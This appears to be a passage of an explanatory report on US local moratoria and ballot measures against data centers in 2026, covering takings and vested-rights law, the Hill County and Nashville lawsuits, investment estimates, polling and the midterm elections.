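Vested rights are often the most useful legal argument for a company that has already started work, because the company can win without overturning the whole moratorium. The judge who exempted Eco TIP West in Chatham County, North Carolina, apparently left the moratorium in place for everyone else. In some states, rights vest once a developer files an application, while others require a permit and substantial spending or construction.

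Many developers add federal claims that a moratorium denied them due process or equal treatment. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes suits across the country in which companies claim that new moratoria expressly target them. A moratorium's timing alone is weak evidence of targeting, since a board may have good reason to study a land use when it receives the first application for it.

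Varnum, a law firm that advises developers, writes in *Michigan's Data Center Moment* (2026) that narrow pauses with clear findings are easier to defend in court than broad ones. Many of the texts in Bommarito's sample contain no findings, so they would be harder to defend by that standard.

### What *Tahoe-Sierra* decided

The leading case on whether a moratorium is a taking comes from Lake Tahoe. In the early 1980s, a regional planning agency stopped nearly all building on much of the land around the lake for 32 months while it wrote a new plan. Landowners argued that the agency had taken all use of their land for that period and so automatically owed them compensation.

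The US Supreme Court rejected that argument 6-3 in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The majority considered the land's value over its whole life, not just during the 32-month ban. Land under a temporary ban keeps much of its value because the owner can expect to build later. The majority also worried that automatic compensation would make planning pauses too expensive and push officials into hasty decisions.

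An owner can still win by showing that a particular pause went too far. To decide that, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): the economic loss, how much the rule disrupted the owner's reasonable investment plans, and the character of the government's action. The *Tahoe-Sierra* majority set no time limit but wrote that a pause longer than a year might deserve "special skepticism." The five-year moratorium in Lochbuie, Colorado, would be much harder to defend under this test than a typical one-year pause.

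The economic loss from a one-year pause is usually too small to support a takings claim. If a developer pays 8 percent annual interest on the full value of an $80 million site, a year's delay costs $6.4 million plus any profit lost by opening late. In *Penn Central*, the Supreme Court cited earlier cases in which owners lost 75 percent or more of their property's value and still received no compensation.

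In August 2026 a federal appeals court made it easier to bring such claims. Nashville's planning commission had put an indefinite hold on an apartment project because the city might want the land for a road. A lower court dismissed the owner's suit as premature because the city had never made a final decision on the permit. The Sixth Circuit reversed on 14 August, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). The judges treated the hold as "a property-use decision made, not a decision delayed," as quoted by inversecondemnation (2026), a property law blog whose author was on the owner's side of the case.

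The ruling allows the owner to sue but doesn't establish that the city owes anything. It binds federal courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, where many local governments have paused data centers. A pause with a fixed end date differs from an indefinite hold, but repeated extensions could make it effectively indefinite. Marengo Township, Michigan, for example, put no limit on how often its board can extend the pause.

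### Hill County's three-week pause

Hill County, Texas, about 55 miles south of Fort Worth, voted 3-2 on 12 May 2026 to pause data center construction in its unincorporated areas for up to a year. It appears to have been the first Texas county to do so. Residents and officials had raised concerns about a 300-acre project by Provident Data Centers, a Dallas developer. County Judge Shane Brassell told The Texas Tribune that he knew of at least eight planned data centers, but only by word of mouth, because developers don't have to disclose their plans to the county.

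Members of the commissioners court knew the vote was legally risky. Before voting for the pause, Brassell said "it's illegal," according to RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), which quotes a recording of the meeting. Commissioner Scotty Hawkins, who voted no, wanted to find "the right way" to adopt a pause. Jim Holcomb replied that there was no right way because a pause was against the law, then voted yes. County Attorney David Holmes told them that no rewording would give them the authority to adopt it. Holcomb later described the vote as "a plea for help" to state leaders.

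Robert Paterson, a land use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, was more optimistic. He told the Tribune that Texas had no good test case, but that Hill County was on "good grounds" because its pause had an end date and a purpose. Those points would help show that a pause was reasonable, but not that a Texas county has the power to adopt one, which was Hill County's main problem. Hill also has no special watershed law like the one that supporters cited in Hood County.

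### RCM Hill's lawsuit

A different developer, RCM Hill, brought the challenge. The company had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million and planned a 1,235-megawatt data center, which at full load would use as much electricity as nearly a million homes. On 13 May it demanded that the county repeal the pause. It sued in federal court in Waco on 27 May and put the county's potential liability at more than $100 million, or about $2,800 for each of Hill County's roughly 36,000 residents.

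The lack of county rules had been valuable to RCM. The company had a letter signed by Brassell stating that the county had no zoning plan and required no building permits. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was about to begin Batch Zero, its group study of connection requests. To take part, a developer had to certify that it held every discretionary local approval it needed, or that it needed none. RCM argued that the pause made it impossible to certify this because the company would now need the county's permission to build.

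On the day of the county's vote, RCM learned that ERCOT had approved its technical studies. It had until 10 July to certify its approvals and until 24 July to post a deposit of $61.75 million, or $50,000 per megawatt. RCM expected that missing Batch Zero would delay it by a year or more, and in one passage of its complaint it put the delay at roughly two years. A short county pause could therefore delay a developer for much longer than the pause lasted.

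RCM's strongest argument was that the county lacked authority. Texas courts recognize an implied county power only if it is indispensable to a power the legislature expressly granted, and they resolve substantial doubt against the county. According to RCM, Hill County cited the public welfare in general terms to justify its pause but did not identify a law that required or allowed a halt to construction. The recorded remarks by county officials made the county's position even harder to defend.

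RCM's taking claim was weaker. The company argued that only a data center justified paying about $100,000 an acre for land that the county appraisal district mostly valued at $7,100 an acre. But the lower figure shows the land still had a use as farmland, so the pause did not make it worthless. RCM had also spent less than $1 million on the project but claimed more than 100 times that amount in damages, so most of the claim must have reflected what the project might have earned or been worth later.

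RCM also sued the three members who had voted yes, partly as individuals, and accused them of knowingly breaking the law. RCM conceded in its complaint that legislative immunity, which protects officials from being sued over their votes, might cover them. Even a weak personal claim can influence members of a small county's governing board, because they may have to hire lawyers before a judge dismisses it.

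### The repeal and the checklist

On 4 June, before any judge had ruled on the pause, the commissioners court voted unanimously to repeal it, 23 days after adopting it and eight days after RCM sued. The county replaced the pause with a checklist for major industrial projects. Developers must report their expected water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and notify nearby residents and local media, according to FOX 4's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit*. In *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*, Rivas Valenzuela (2026) described the new policy as a way to make large projects more transparent.

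Brassell told Tribune reporter Goldenstein that the checklist was based on several state laws and was on firmer legal ground. The checklist addresses his complaint that the county learned about projects by word of mouth. But it doesn't appear to let the county refuse a project, so a developer that fills it out truthfully can probably still build. For the same reason, it should interfere less with RCM's certification to ERCOT.

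Brassell still considered the pause a success. He said it had given the county time to write the checklist and learn about other projects. He also said that some "less desirable" projects, whose developers were "maybe not the most honest," had left. His claim about the departures is plausible, because a developer with little money may not be able to wait or go to court. But it's hard to check, since the county had no official list of projects before the pause, and a departure within three weeks could have had other causes.

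The repeal did not automatically end RCM's lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in *First English* (1987) that if a rule amounts to a taking, the government owes compensation for the time the rule was in force, even if it is later withdrawn. But a claim for 23 days would be much smaller than one for the loss of the whole project. In August, Governor Abbott's audit led ERCOT to suspend Batch Zero for everyone, so RCM would also struggle to blame the county for any delay after that. It isn't clear whether the company has continued the case.

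### Rulings in California and Tennessee

Imperial County, in the southeastern corner of California, adopted an emergency moratorium to give officials time to study large data centers. Dodd (2026), in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*, reported in September that the court had struck it down because the county had too little evidence of a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare.

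California counties can adopt emergency pauses, but the ruling shows that these pauses are vulnerable in court if a county doesn't justify the emergency, as the statute requires. General worries about water and power may justify an ordinary planning study but not an emergency pause. Imperial County's loss was limited because it began drafting a new pause to address the court's objection, and the disputed data center still had to undergo an environmental review.

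Nashville did better in federal court. DC BLOX, an Atlanta company, planned a data center beside the city's zoo, which feared for its animals. More than 500,000 people signed a petition against the project. On 21 July the Metro Council, the city's governing body, voted unanimously to stop issuing data center permits until 1 December, Nashville Scene reported. It also passed strict permanent rules at the same meeting.

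DC BLOX sued on 11 August. It called the pause "a targeted attack," claimed vested rights and emphasized that the property had previously housed a data center, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). By 7 October a federal judge had largely dismissed the suit, Akers reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. One reason was that the developer had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*, which appears to concern the same decision.

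That ruling helps the city but doesn't establish that every similar pause is lawful. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so DC BLOX could correct its claims and try again. A hearing on the company's challenge to the dismissal was scheduled for 1 December, but its outcome isn't clear.

### When DC BLOX's rights vested

By then the main dispute was over the permanent rules, which don't allow a data center on the site. DC BLOX applied for a building permit on 29 May, almost eight weeks before the council's vote. *Nashville data center moratorium expiring as fight over zoo project reignites* (Elliott, 2026) reported that Joey Hargis, the city's zoning administrator, concluded that he had to judge the application by the rules in force on 29 May. There were no rules for data centers at the time.

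Hargis had first classified the project as an office, then as a warehouse after he received floor plans on 17 July, four days before the vote. The existing zoning allowed both uses. Council member Courtney Johnston objected that this approach let developers claim vested rights with incomplete applications. She said they "could draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and call it a site plan, according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026).

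Johnston's snowman example was an exaggeration, but the problem with early vesting is real. Developers can rush in rough plans as soon as they hear that a council may act if any filing is enough to vest their rights. But waiting until every drawing is complete lets a city change its rules after a company has spent heavily in reliance on them. DC BLOX already knew about the opposition when it paid $23 million for the property in July, which makes it harder for the company to argue that the new rules came as a surprise.

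On 3 December, two days after the pause expired, the city's Board of Zoning Appeals ruled that DC BLOX could not proceed under the old rules (Montesinos, 2026, *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*). The company can appeal to a court (Elliott, *Data center planned for Nashville Zoo area faces setback*). The pause lasted about four months, but the rules passed alongside it could keep data centers off the site permanently.

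The city also considered buying the property through eminent domain, which lets a government take land if it pays the owner. That would cost far more than a pause but would avoid the question of whether the new rules apply.

### A pause can fail without a judge

The county board in Logan County, Illinois, approved a 12-month moratorium in May, but the state's attorney, who is the county's own lawyer, declared it invalid. Olsen (2026), in *Data center moratorium declared invalid*, reported in July that this allowed the county to resume considering a $5 billion data center that Hut 8, a bitcoin mining and data center company, wanted to build near Latham. A vote was possible as early as August, but the outcome isn't clear.

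The pauses in Logan County and Hill County both ended before any court had ruled. Many rural counties have one or two lawyers and little money for litigation, so a credible legal threat may be enough to end a moratorium. But developers can't always count on courts for approval. In Hood County, Texas, a judge dismissed a suit that sought automatic approval of two projects, KERA News reported.

### What the $156 billion figure measures

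The most widely quoted estimate of the business effects comes from Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by the AI security company 10a Labs. It estimated that $156 billion worth of projects were blocked or delayed amid local opposition in 2025. Data Center Watch identifies disputed data centers from public information and adds up their announced investment.

Its first report, in March 2025, counted $64 billion in projects, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. A second report counted $98 billion between late March and June 2025. If the annual total includes all $98 billion, more than 60 percent of that total came from about three months. A few very large proposals can therefore change the total a great deal, so a rise between periods doesn't necessarily mean that opposition grew at the same rate.

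The total also combines delayed and canceled projects, so a $10 billion campus that opens six months late counts as much as one that is never built. Opposition may not be the main cause of a delay, because developers also have trouble getting electricity, equipment, tenants and loans.

Announced values can be far higher than the money at stake. RCM Hill's 1,235-megawatt data center would cost more than $12 billion to build, not counting servers, at a common rough estimate of $10 million per megawatt. RCM had spent less than $1 million and did not yet own the land.

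Heatmap, an energy news and research company, published a narrower count that included only cancellations. It found that developers canceled at least 25 projects after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024. The projects canceled in 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts in total. This is a better measure of what opposition stopped, though some of those developers might have canceled anyway.

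### How investors see the risk

Developers and investors treat local opposition as a business risk. In an October 2025 securities filing, months before the February votes, Microsoft listed "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" among the things that could delay its construction. Companies have legal reasons to list every plausible risk, so the filing doesn't show how much money Microsoft expected to lose.

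Smaller developers may be more exposed. RCM alleged that large data center operators broke off talks about its site after the Hill County vote made national news, and that lenders and investors lost interest in funding its deposit as soon as they heard about the pause. RCM had an incentive to exaggerate the harm, but the reaction is believable because a lender can often choose another project more easily than it can predict how a Texas court will rule.

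K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026), a law firm alert, describes legal strategies for protecting these investments as "continually evolving." A developer can reduce the risk by getting written confirmation of the zoning before buying land, making the purchase conditional on approvals, and filing complete applications early. Filing early may also encourage the rush of applications that many pauses are meant to prevent.

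### Whether projects move or die

Some developers take their projects elsewhere. The company behind the Read Boulevard proposal in New Orleans said it would go to another parish. In Howell Township, Michigan, the developer withdrew but spoke of giving the township time to write its rules, which left open a return. Neither Data Center Watch's dollar total nor Heatmap's count measures how often developers later build the same capacity elsewhere.

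The answer probably depends on who is building. A large technology company can seek computing capacity at several sites at once, so losing one may only raise its costs or slow it down. RCM's business was to assemble land and a grid connection in one place and then attract an operator. If that site fails, RCM can lose everything it spent there, while the operator it hoped to attract can lease space in another county. A pause can therefore end a project without much reducing the number of data centers in the country.

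Moving a project is becoming harder as more places adopt pauses, and access to power limits the choice of sites. A company may wait years for a grid connection, and it can't always transfer its place in the queue to a new location. Local opposition may therefore have a larger effect in regions where few sites have enough power.

### The industry's case

The Data Center Coalition, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, argues that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue. In a 2025 study for the coalition, the accounting firm PwC estimated that the industry supported 4.7 million US jobs in 2023 and contributed $162.7 billion in federal, state and local taxes. In Hill County, developers told commissioners that their projects would help pay for schools and roads.

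The national jobs total includes jobs at suppliers and at businesses where data center employees spend their wages. Many of those jobs are far from any data center, so the total is a poor guide to what a township would gain. Property tax revenue is the stronger local argument, partly because a data center adds few children to the schools.

The industry also has a reasonable complaint that it is unfair for a company to spend months on a project that local rules allow, only for a board to change those rules when opponents appear. Long or repeatedly extended pauses make this worse, because the developer must keep paying for land and studies without knowing when it will get a decision. But developers contribute to the problem when they keep a project confidential until late in the process.

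### Company pledges and whether they bind

In January 2026, Microsoft announced a plan called "Community-First AI Infrastructure." The company promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers and to replenish more water than it uses. It also said it would not ask local governments to reduce its property taxes. These promises addressed several of the main complaints at township meetings.

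Microsoft also set a goal of using water 40 percent more efficiently by 2030. That target doesn't limit total water use. If the company doubled its computing while cutting water use per unit by 40 percent, it would use 20 percent more water. Because the target is an average for the whole company, a town with a small aquifer still needs a limit on the gallons that one data center can withdraw.

In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies signed a "Ratepayer Protection Pledge" at the White House. They promised to pay for the new power supply and grid upgrades their data centers need. That promise would address much of the concern about customers paying for new equipment but, like the large-load tariffs, might not prevent higher wholesale prices.

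Neither Microsoft's plan nor the White House pledge is a contract with the people who live near a data center, so a township can't sue a company just for breaking a public promise. Voluntary pledges also don't cover developers that never signed them, such as RCM Hill, even if they later lease the building to a company that did.

A promise becomes binding when a company puts it in an enforceable agreement or a government makes it a condition of approval. DTE's contract for the data center in Saline Township, Michigan, requires minimum payments for power, and the township's court settlement limits the project's noise and cooling. Boards can also use a pause to write standards for every developer, but only on matters that state law lets them regulate. In Madison, Wisconsin, state law does not let the city regulate water and energy use.

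## Opposition in both parties and the 2026 elections

On 7 February 2026 the executive committee of the Texas Republican Party unanimously adopted a resolution against building more data centers in the state. Senator Sanders, one of the most left-wing members of Congress, had called for a national moratorium in December. By November most voters in both parties opposed a data center in their community, and opponents won almost every local ballot measure on the subject.

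### Supporters and opponents in each party

The Texas committee and Sanders had partly different reasons. The committee's language, as reused by the Hood County Commissioners Court, cites drought, strain on the power grid and higher costs for consumers. The court also wanted data centers to comply with two state laws on infrastructure security, one of which restricts contracts with companies tied to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Sanders's bill would keep its ban in place until Congress regulated AI itself. A Texas Republican could therefore accept a data center that had its own power and water, while Sanders would still oppose it. Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had also raised concerns about unchecked construction and rising electric rates.

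*Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) describes President Trump as perhaps the industry's biggest booster. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster construction of data centers and power plants to keep the United States ahead of China. Some Democrats, including Governor Mills of Maine and the chief executive of DeKalb County, Georgia, saw local benefits in the jobs or tax revenue from data centers.

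Members of Congress were further apart by party than voters were. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

### What the polls asked

In March 2026 Gallup (2026) asked US adults whether they favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence." Seventy-one percent were opposed and 27 percent were in favor. Opposition was 75 percent among Democrats, 74 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans. The gap between the parties was wider for strong opposition, which was 56 percent among Democrats and 39 percent among Republicans.

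The most recent poll found less opposition. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* surveyed 1,045 likely voters on 15–17 November. Fifty-seven percent would oppose a data center in their community and 35 percent would support one. Gallup and Rasmussen asked different questions of different groups, so the lower figure doesn't mean opposition fell after March. Gallup's question tied the data center to AI, while Rasmussen's summary mentions only "a data center."

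Two surveys from the same month suggest how much such differences matter. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 49 percent of respondents in a survey completed in March opposed new data centers in their area, 22 points below Gallup's figure. Mentioning AI may account for part of the gap, since it can raise worries about jobs or the technology itself. Only an experiment that gave similar people different versions of the question could measure the effect.

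Poll results also depend on which answers respondents can choose. In August, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 1,000 adults and found that 65 percent opposed a local data center, including 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). About one in nine supported one. Almost a quarter took neither side, so the survey probably offered a neutral answer. In Gallup's poll, only 3 percent gave no opinion.

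Polls that repeat the same question track the trend better, and they show growing opposition. In Annenberg's polls, opposition rose from 49 percent in March to 61 percent in a survey of 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July. In Rasmussen's, it rose from 52 percent in July to 57 percent in November.

Question wording also affects how important the issue looks. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in an NBC News exit poll in November said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But in NBC's October poll, only 3 percent called AI data centers the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Both results can be true because a voter can have several major concerns but only one top concern.

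### From Georgia to Monterey Park

Georgia held the first big electoral test in November 2025. Democrats won two seats on the five-member Public Service Commission, which Republicans had controlled for almost thirty years. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes data centers' effect on power bills as a major campaign issue. However, Fortune pointed out that no exit poll had asked whether voters had data centers in mind, and bills had also risen for other reasons. Democrats won a third seat in November 2026, which gave them control of the commission.

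In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved what was reportedly the first referendum in the country aimed at limiting data centers. The developer Vantage was planning a $15 billion campus there for OpenAI and Oracle. The campus would need 3.5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as about 2.8 million homes use, according to Ballotpedia News (2026). The measure requires voter approval for future large tax-financing districts, which use the new property taxes from a development to pay for its infrastructure, but it did not cancel the campus.

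Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, went further on 2 June. Its voters considered a permanent ban, the first in California, and early results pointed to an easy win, according to Baustin (2026), in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*. In the final count, about 90 percent voted for it. The city council had already passed ordinances against data centers, so the vote mainly made the ban harder for a later council to repeal.

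### The measures of 3 November

On 3 November, 41 local measures on data centers were on the ballot in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centers in 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures.

Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, sorted 50 measures from the whole year into four types:

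| Type | Number | What the measures do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans and moratoria | 24 | Prohibit data centers or pause permits, often for centers of 25 MW or more | Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter |
| Advisory questions | 10 | Tell officials what residents want, without binding them | Bloomington, Illinois, asked whether to pause data centers |
| Specific projects | 9 | Uphold or reject a rezoning, bonds or an agreement for one site | Clarksville, Arkansas, scheduled votes on bonds for a data center |
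| Approval and zoning rules | 7 | Require voter approval, financial guarantees or new zoning | Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires a vote on very large projects at a former industrial site |

The Janesville measure gives residents a veto over projects that cost more than $450 million. A developer had proposed an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus on the site, which is above that threshold.

According to Montminy, a yes vote restricted data centers in 28 of the November measures and supported them in the other 13. Voters approved 27 of the restrictions and rejected all 13 measures that favored data centers, so a tendency to reject ballot measures does not by itself explain the opponents' wins.

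The 40-to-1 result still overstates opposition nationwide, because residents are most likely to organize a petition where a project has already angered people. In a September count by the elections site Ballotpedia, 31 of 38 measures had reached the ballot by petition. The total also includes a measure in Emporia, Kansas, that concerned battery storage.

In Ohio, a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments restricting hyperscale data centers in ten cities and villages, and all of them passed. Ruddock reported that several won more than 70 percent of the vote. One of those was in Urbana, whose council had paused data centers earlier in the year. Urbana is in a heavily Republican county, so that result almost certainly required many Republican votes. A council can repeal its own pause, but changing the charter again would normally require another public vote.

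No state voted on a statewide measure. Organizers in Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts but did not collect the required 413,487 signatures by July. They are now aiming for the November 2027 ballot. In Frederick County, Maryland, a court ruling kept a local referendum off the ballot.

### Why Harwood voted differently

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against a measure to tighten reviews of large industrial projects. It would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a project, according to Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. The measure would not have affected a multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital was already building there.

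Both Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, and the measure's supporters objected to descriptions of the result as a simple referendum on data centers. Supporters said a campaign against the measure had played a major role in its defeat, according to the Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). The vote is therefore weak evidence that Harwood's residents wanted more data centers.

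### The December votes

By 13 November, voters had decided 47 local measures in 2026, and 46 of the results limited data centers (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Four more measures were scheduled for December. Clarksville residents voted on 1 December on two measures to uphold up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center, but it isn't clear how they voted. A rejection would remove that financing but would not directly decide whether the developer could build.

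Hollis, Maine, votes on 8 December on a 180-day pause on data centers. The select board lowered the pause's size threshold from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, so it would cover even fairly small centers. On 15 December, Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on centers that need 25 megawatts or more, proposed in response to a project that still needs city approval.

### The Texas Senate race

Democrat James Talarico defeated Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general, in the US Senate race in Texas. With 96 percent of the expected vote counted, Talarico had 55 percent and Paxton 43 percent, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). No Democrat had won a Senate seat in Texas since 1988.

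Talarico wanted to end Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers, though the state legislature makes that decision, not a US senator. Paxton released a four-point plan on data centers in August, and Democrats questioned his motives, according to *Paxton rolls out data center plan; Talarico questions his motives* (Barker, 2026).

On 11 August, while Hood County's request for Paxton's opinion was still pending, Love reported that his campaign had received thousands of dollars from the data center industry. The donations created an apparent conflict of interest, but there is no evidence that they influenced the opinion or its timing. Texas law normally gives the attorney general 180 days to answer, so the opinion was not yet overdue when Love reported the donations. The sum was also small for this Senate race. *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* (Cobler,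 2026) described its campaigns as the most expensive Senate campaigns in the country.

Radcliffe (2026), in *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*, emphasized other factors in Paxton's defeat, namely Talarico's appeal to religious voters, Republicans' unease about Paxton's scandals, and the growth of the suburbs. The published results do not show how many people would have voted differently without the data center issue.

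### The Texas governor's race and an Ohio recall

Data centers were a bigger issue in the race for Texas governor. Democrat Gina Hinojosa campaigned on a moratorium that would last until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Stanciuc reported that she defeated Greg Abbott after blaming him for the speed of construction.

But Abbott's audit had already stopped new grid connections, and on 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. By election day both candidates supported some kind of halt, though voters may still have blamed Abbott for the projects he had encouraged earlier.

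Residents of Piqua, Ohio, a city of about 20,000, voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a Meta data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts. This is clearer evidence because voters in a recall are judging particular officials' records, so national politics is less likely to explain the result. Officials in other small cities now have reason to think they could lose their jobs for approving a project.

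### Did data centers decide the midterms?

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress and governorships in several states, and commentators disagreed about how much the issue of data centers had helped them. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, argued that a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district was a sign of the issue's influence. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, listed other causes, including high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses for the president's party.

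In exit polls, most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most Republicans were also opposed, but those who were still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. The polls can't show whether the issue changed the minds of a smaller group of voters, which could still decide a close race.

Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, released a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026). A party can lead on an issue without gaining votes from it, because many of the people who prefer its position already support the party.

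Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when it published its analysis had pro-AI records. This finding needs a comparison with Republicans who kept their seats in similarly competitive districts. If most of them also had pro-AI records, those records would do little to explain why the others lost.

However, Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis cited by Reason. That doesn't prove the ads hurt them, because candidates in harder races may have been more likely to use the issue. Reason suggested that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which made it difficult for Democrats to stand out.

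### Campaign advertising and industry money

Estimates of advertising on the issue vary widely because they measure different things. AdImpact, which tracks political advertising, found 15,000 television airings related to data centers, worth $7.6 million, by early September, according to MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026). By late September, more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centers, according to Greenwood's *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (2026).

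*The AI Election* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Tech Oversight, put ad spending at about $60 million across 136 federal and governors' races. That figure included ads about AI and holding technology companies accountable, as well as ads about data centers. The highest figure came on 31 October from Otterbein and Thompson's *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (2026). Such totals can include the full cost of an ad that attacks an opponent over prices and mentions data centers only briefly, so they are a better measure of how often candidates raised the issue than of how much they spent on it.

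The AI industry spent heavily too. Major donors to Leading the Future, a political action committee that can raise unlimited sums, included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. The committee and its affiliates spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona, Ruddock reported. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, received $4.5 million in AI money, according to Newsweek. Annie Andrews, who ran ads calling Graham "Data Center Darline," defeated her.

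Industry money did not stop the local measures either. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, campaigned heavily in Ohio, where voters sided against data centers in all 21 local measures. In the state's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, by about five points. The local measures that passed with more than 70 percent of the vote had much wider margins but covered only a few communities.

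## How the local pauses compare, and how far they spread

By mid-November 2026, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centers, but boards and councils had adopted several hundred restrictions without a public vote. The table compares 15 pauses that took effect with the one that Hood County, Texas, rejected. "General zoning" means that the local government can zone land but did not rely on a state moratorium statute.

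| Place | Trigger | Legal power | Instrument | First term | Exemptions | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howell Township, Mich. | Proposal | General zoning | Ordinance | 6 months | Waiver if no effect on health or safety | Developer withdrew; status unclear |
| Sterling Heights, Mich. | Precaution | General zoning | Resolution | 12 months | None reported | In force |
| Mason, Mich. | Plan for a new zoning district | General zoning | Resolution | About 10 weeks | None reported | Ended early; council later repealed the new rules |
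| Hood County, Texas | Proposals | Disputed | Draft order | 6 months | Complete applications; waivers | Rejected twice |
| Hill County, Texas | Proposals | Doubtful | Commissioners' vote | 1 year | None reported | Repealed after 23 days |
| New Orleans | Proposal | Zoning, including interim districts | Motion, then ordinance | 1 year | Small server rooms; appeals | In force; permanent rules proposed |
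| Baltimore County, Md. | Expected proposal | General zoning | Council bill | About 1 year | None reported | Extended through 2027 |
| Prince George's County, Md. | Approved project | General zoning | Executive order and council resolution | Under 4 months; 180 days | None reported | New council pause of up to 2 years in force |
| Coweta County, Ga. | Proposals | General zoning | Commissioners' vote | 180 days | None reported | New rules; Project Sail approved |
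| DeKalb County, Ga. | Proposal | General zoning | Resolution | 100 days | Existing centers | Extended to 30 September; status since then unclear |
| Chatham County, N.C. | Precaution, by the county's account | Moratorium statute | Ordinance | 1 year | Vested projects, under state law | In force, except for one developer |
| Madison, Wis. | Precaution | Moratorium statute | Ordinance | 1 year | Centers up to 10,000 sq ft | In force; new rules before the council |
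| Denver | Project under construction | General zoning | Ordinance | 1 year | Approved projects | In force |
| Lochbuie, Colo. | Precaution | General zoning | Town vote | 5 years | None reported | In force |
| Tulsa, Okla. | Project under construction | General zoning | Council vote | About 9 months | Two phases of Project Anthem | In force; extension likely |
| Nashville | Proposal | General zoning | Council vote | About 4 months | None reported | Expired; permanent rules in force |

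### What most of the pauses had in common

Eleven of the 16 pauses had a first term of six months to a year. Bommarito found similar lengths in a larger sample, where the middle half of the 154 moratoria with a stated length ran from 182 to 365 days. But first terms understate how long developers wait. Baltimore County's pause could now last almost two years, and on 9 November the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5-0 to keep its pause until 30 June 2027, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

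Most of the pauses in the table followed a particular project, partly because reporters cover disputes more than routine votes, which makes those pauses easier to find. *Michigan Moratoria* covers the quieter cases better. It records no local project or formal application at the time of the vote for eight of its adopted pauses, including those in Saginaw, Northville and Grand Blanc Township, and links six others to a particular project or site. By September, local and state governments were increasingly acting before anyone had proposed a data center, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

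The usual legal justification was a gap in the zoning code. The codes in New Orleans, Madison, Chatham County and DeKalb County did not define a data center. Bommarito's paper gives the share of texts that cite such a gap as 34.5 percent in one passage and 39.8 percent in another. More texts cite the environment or electricity.

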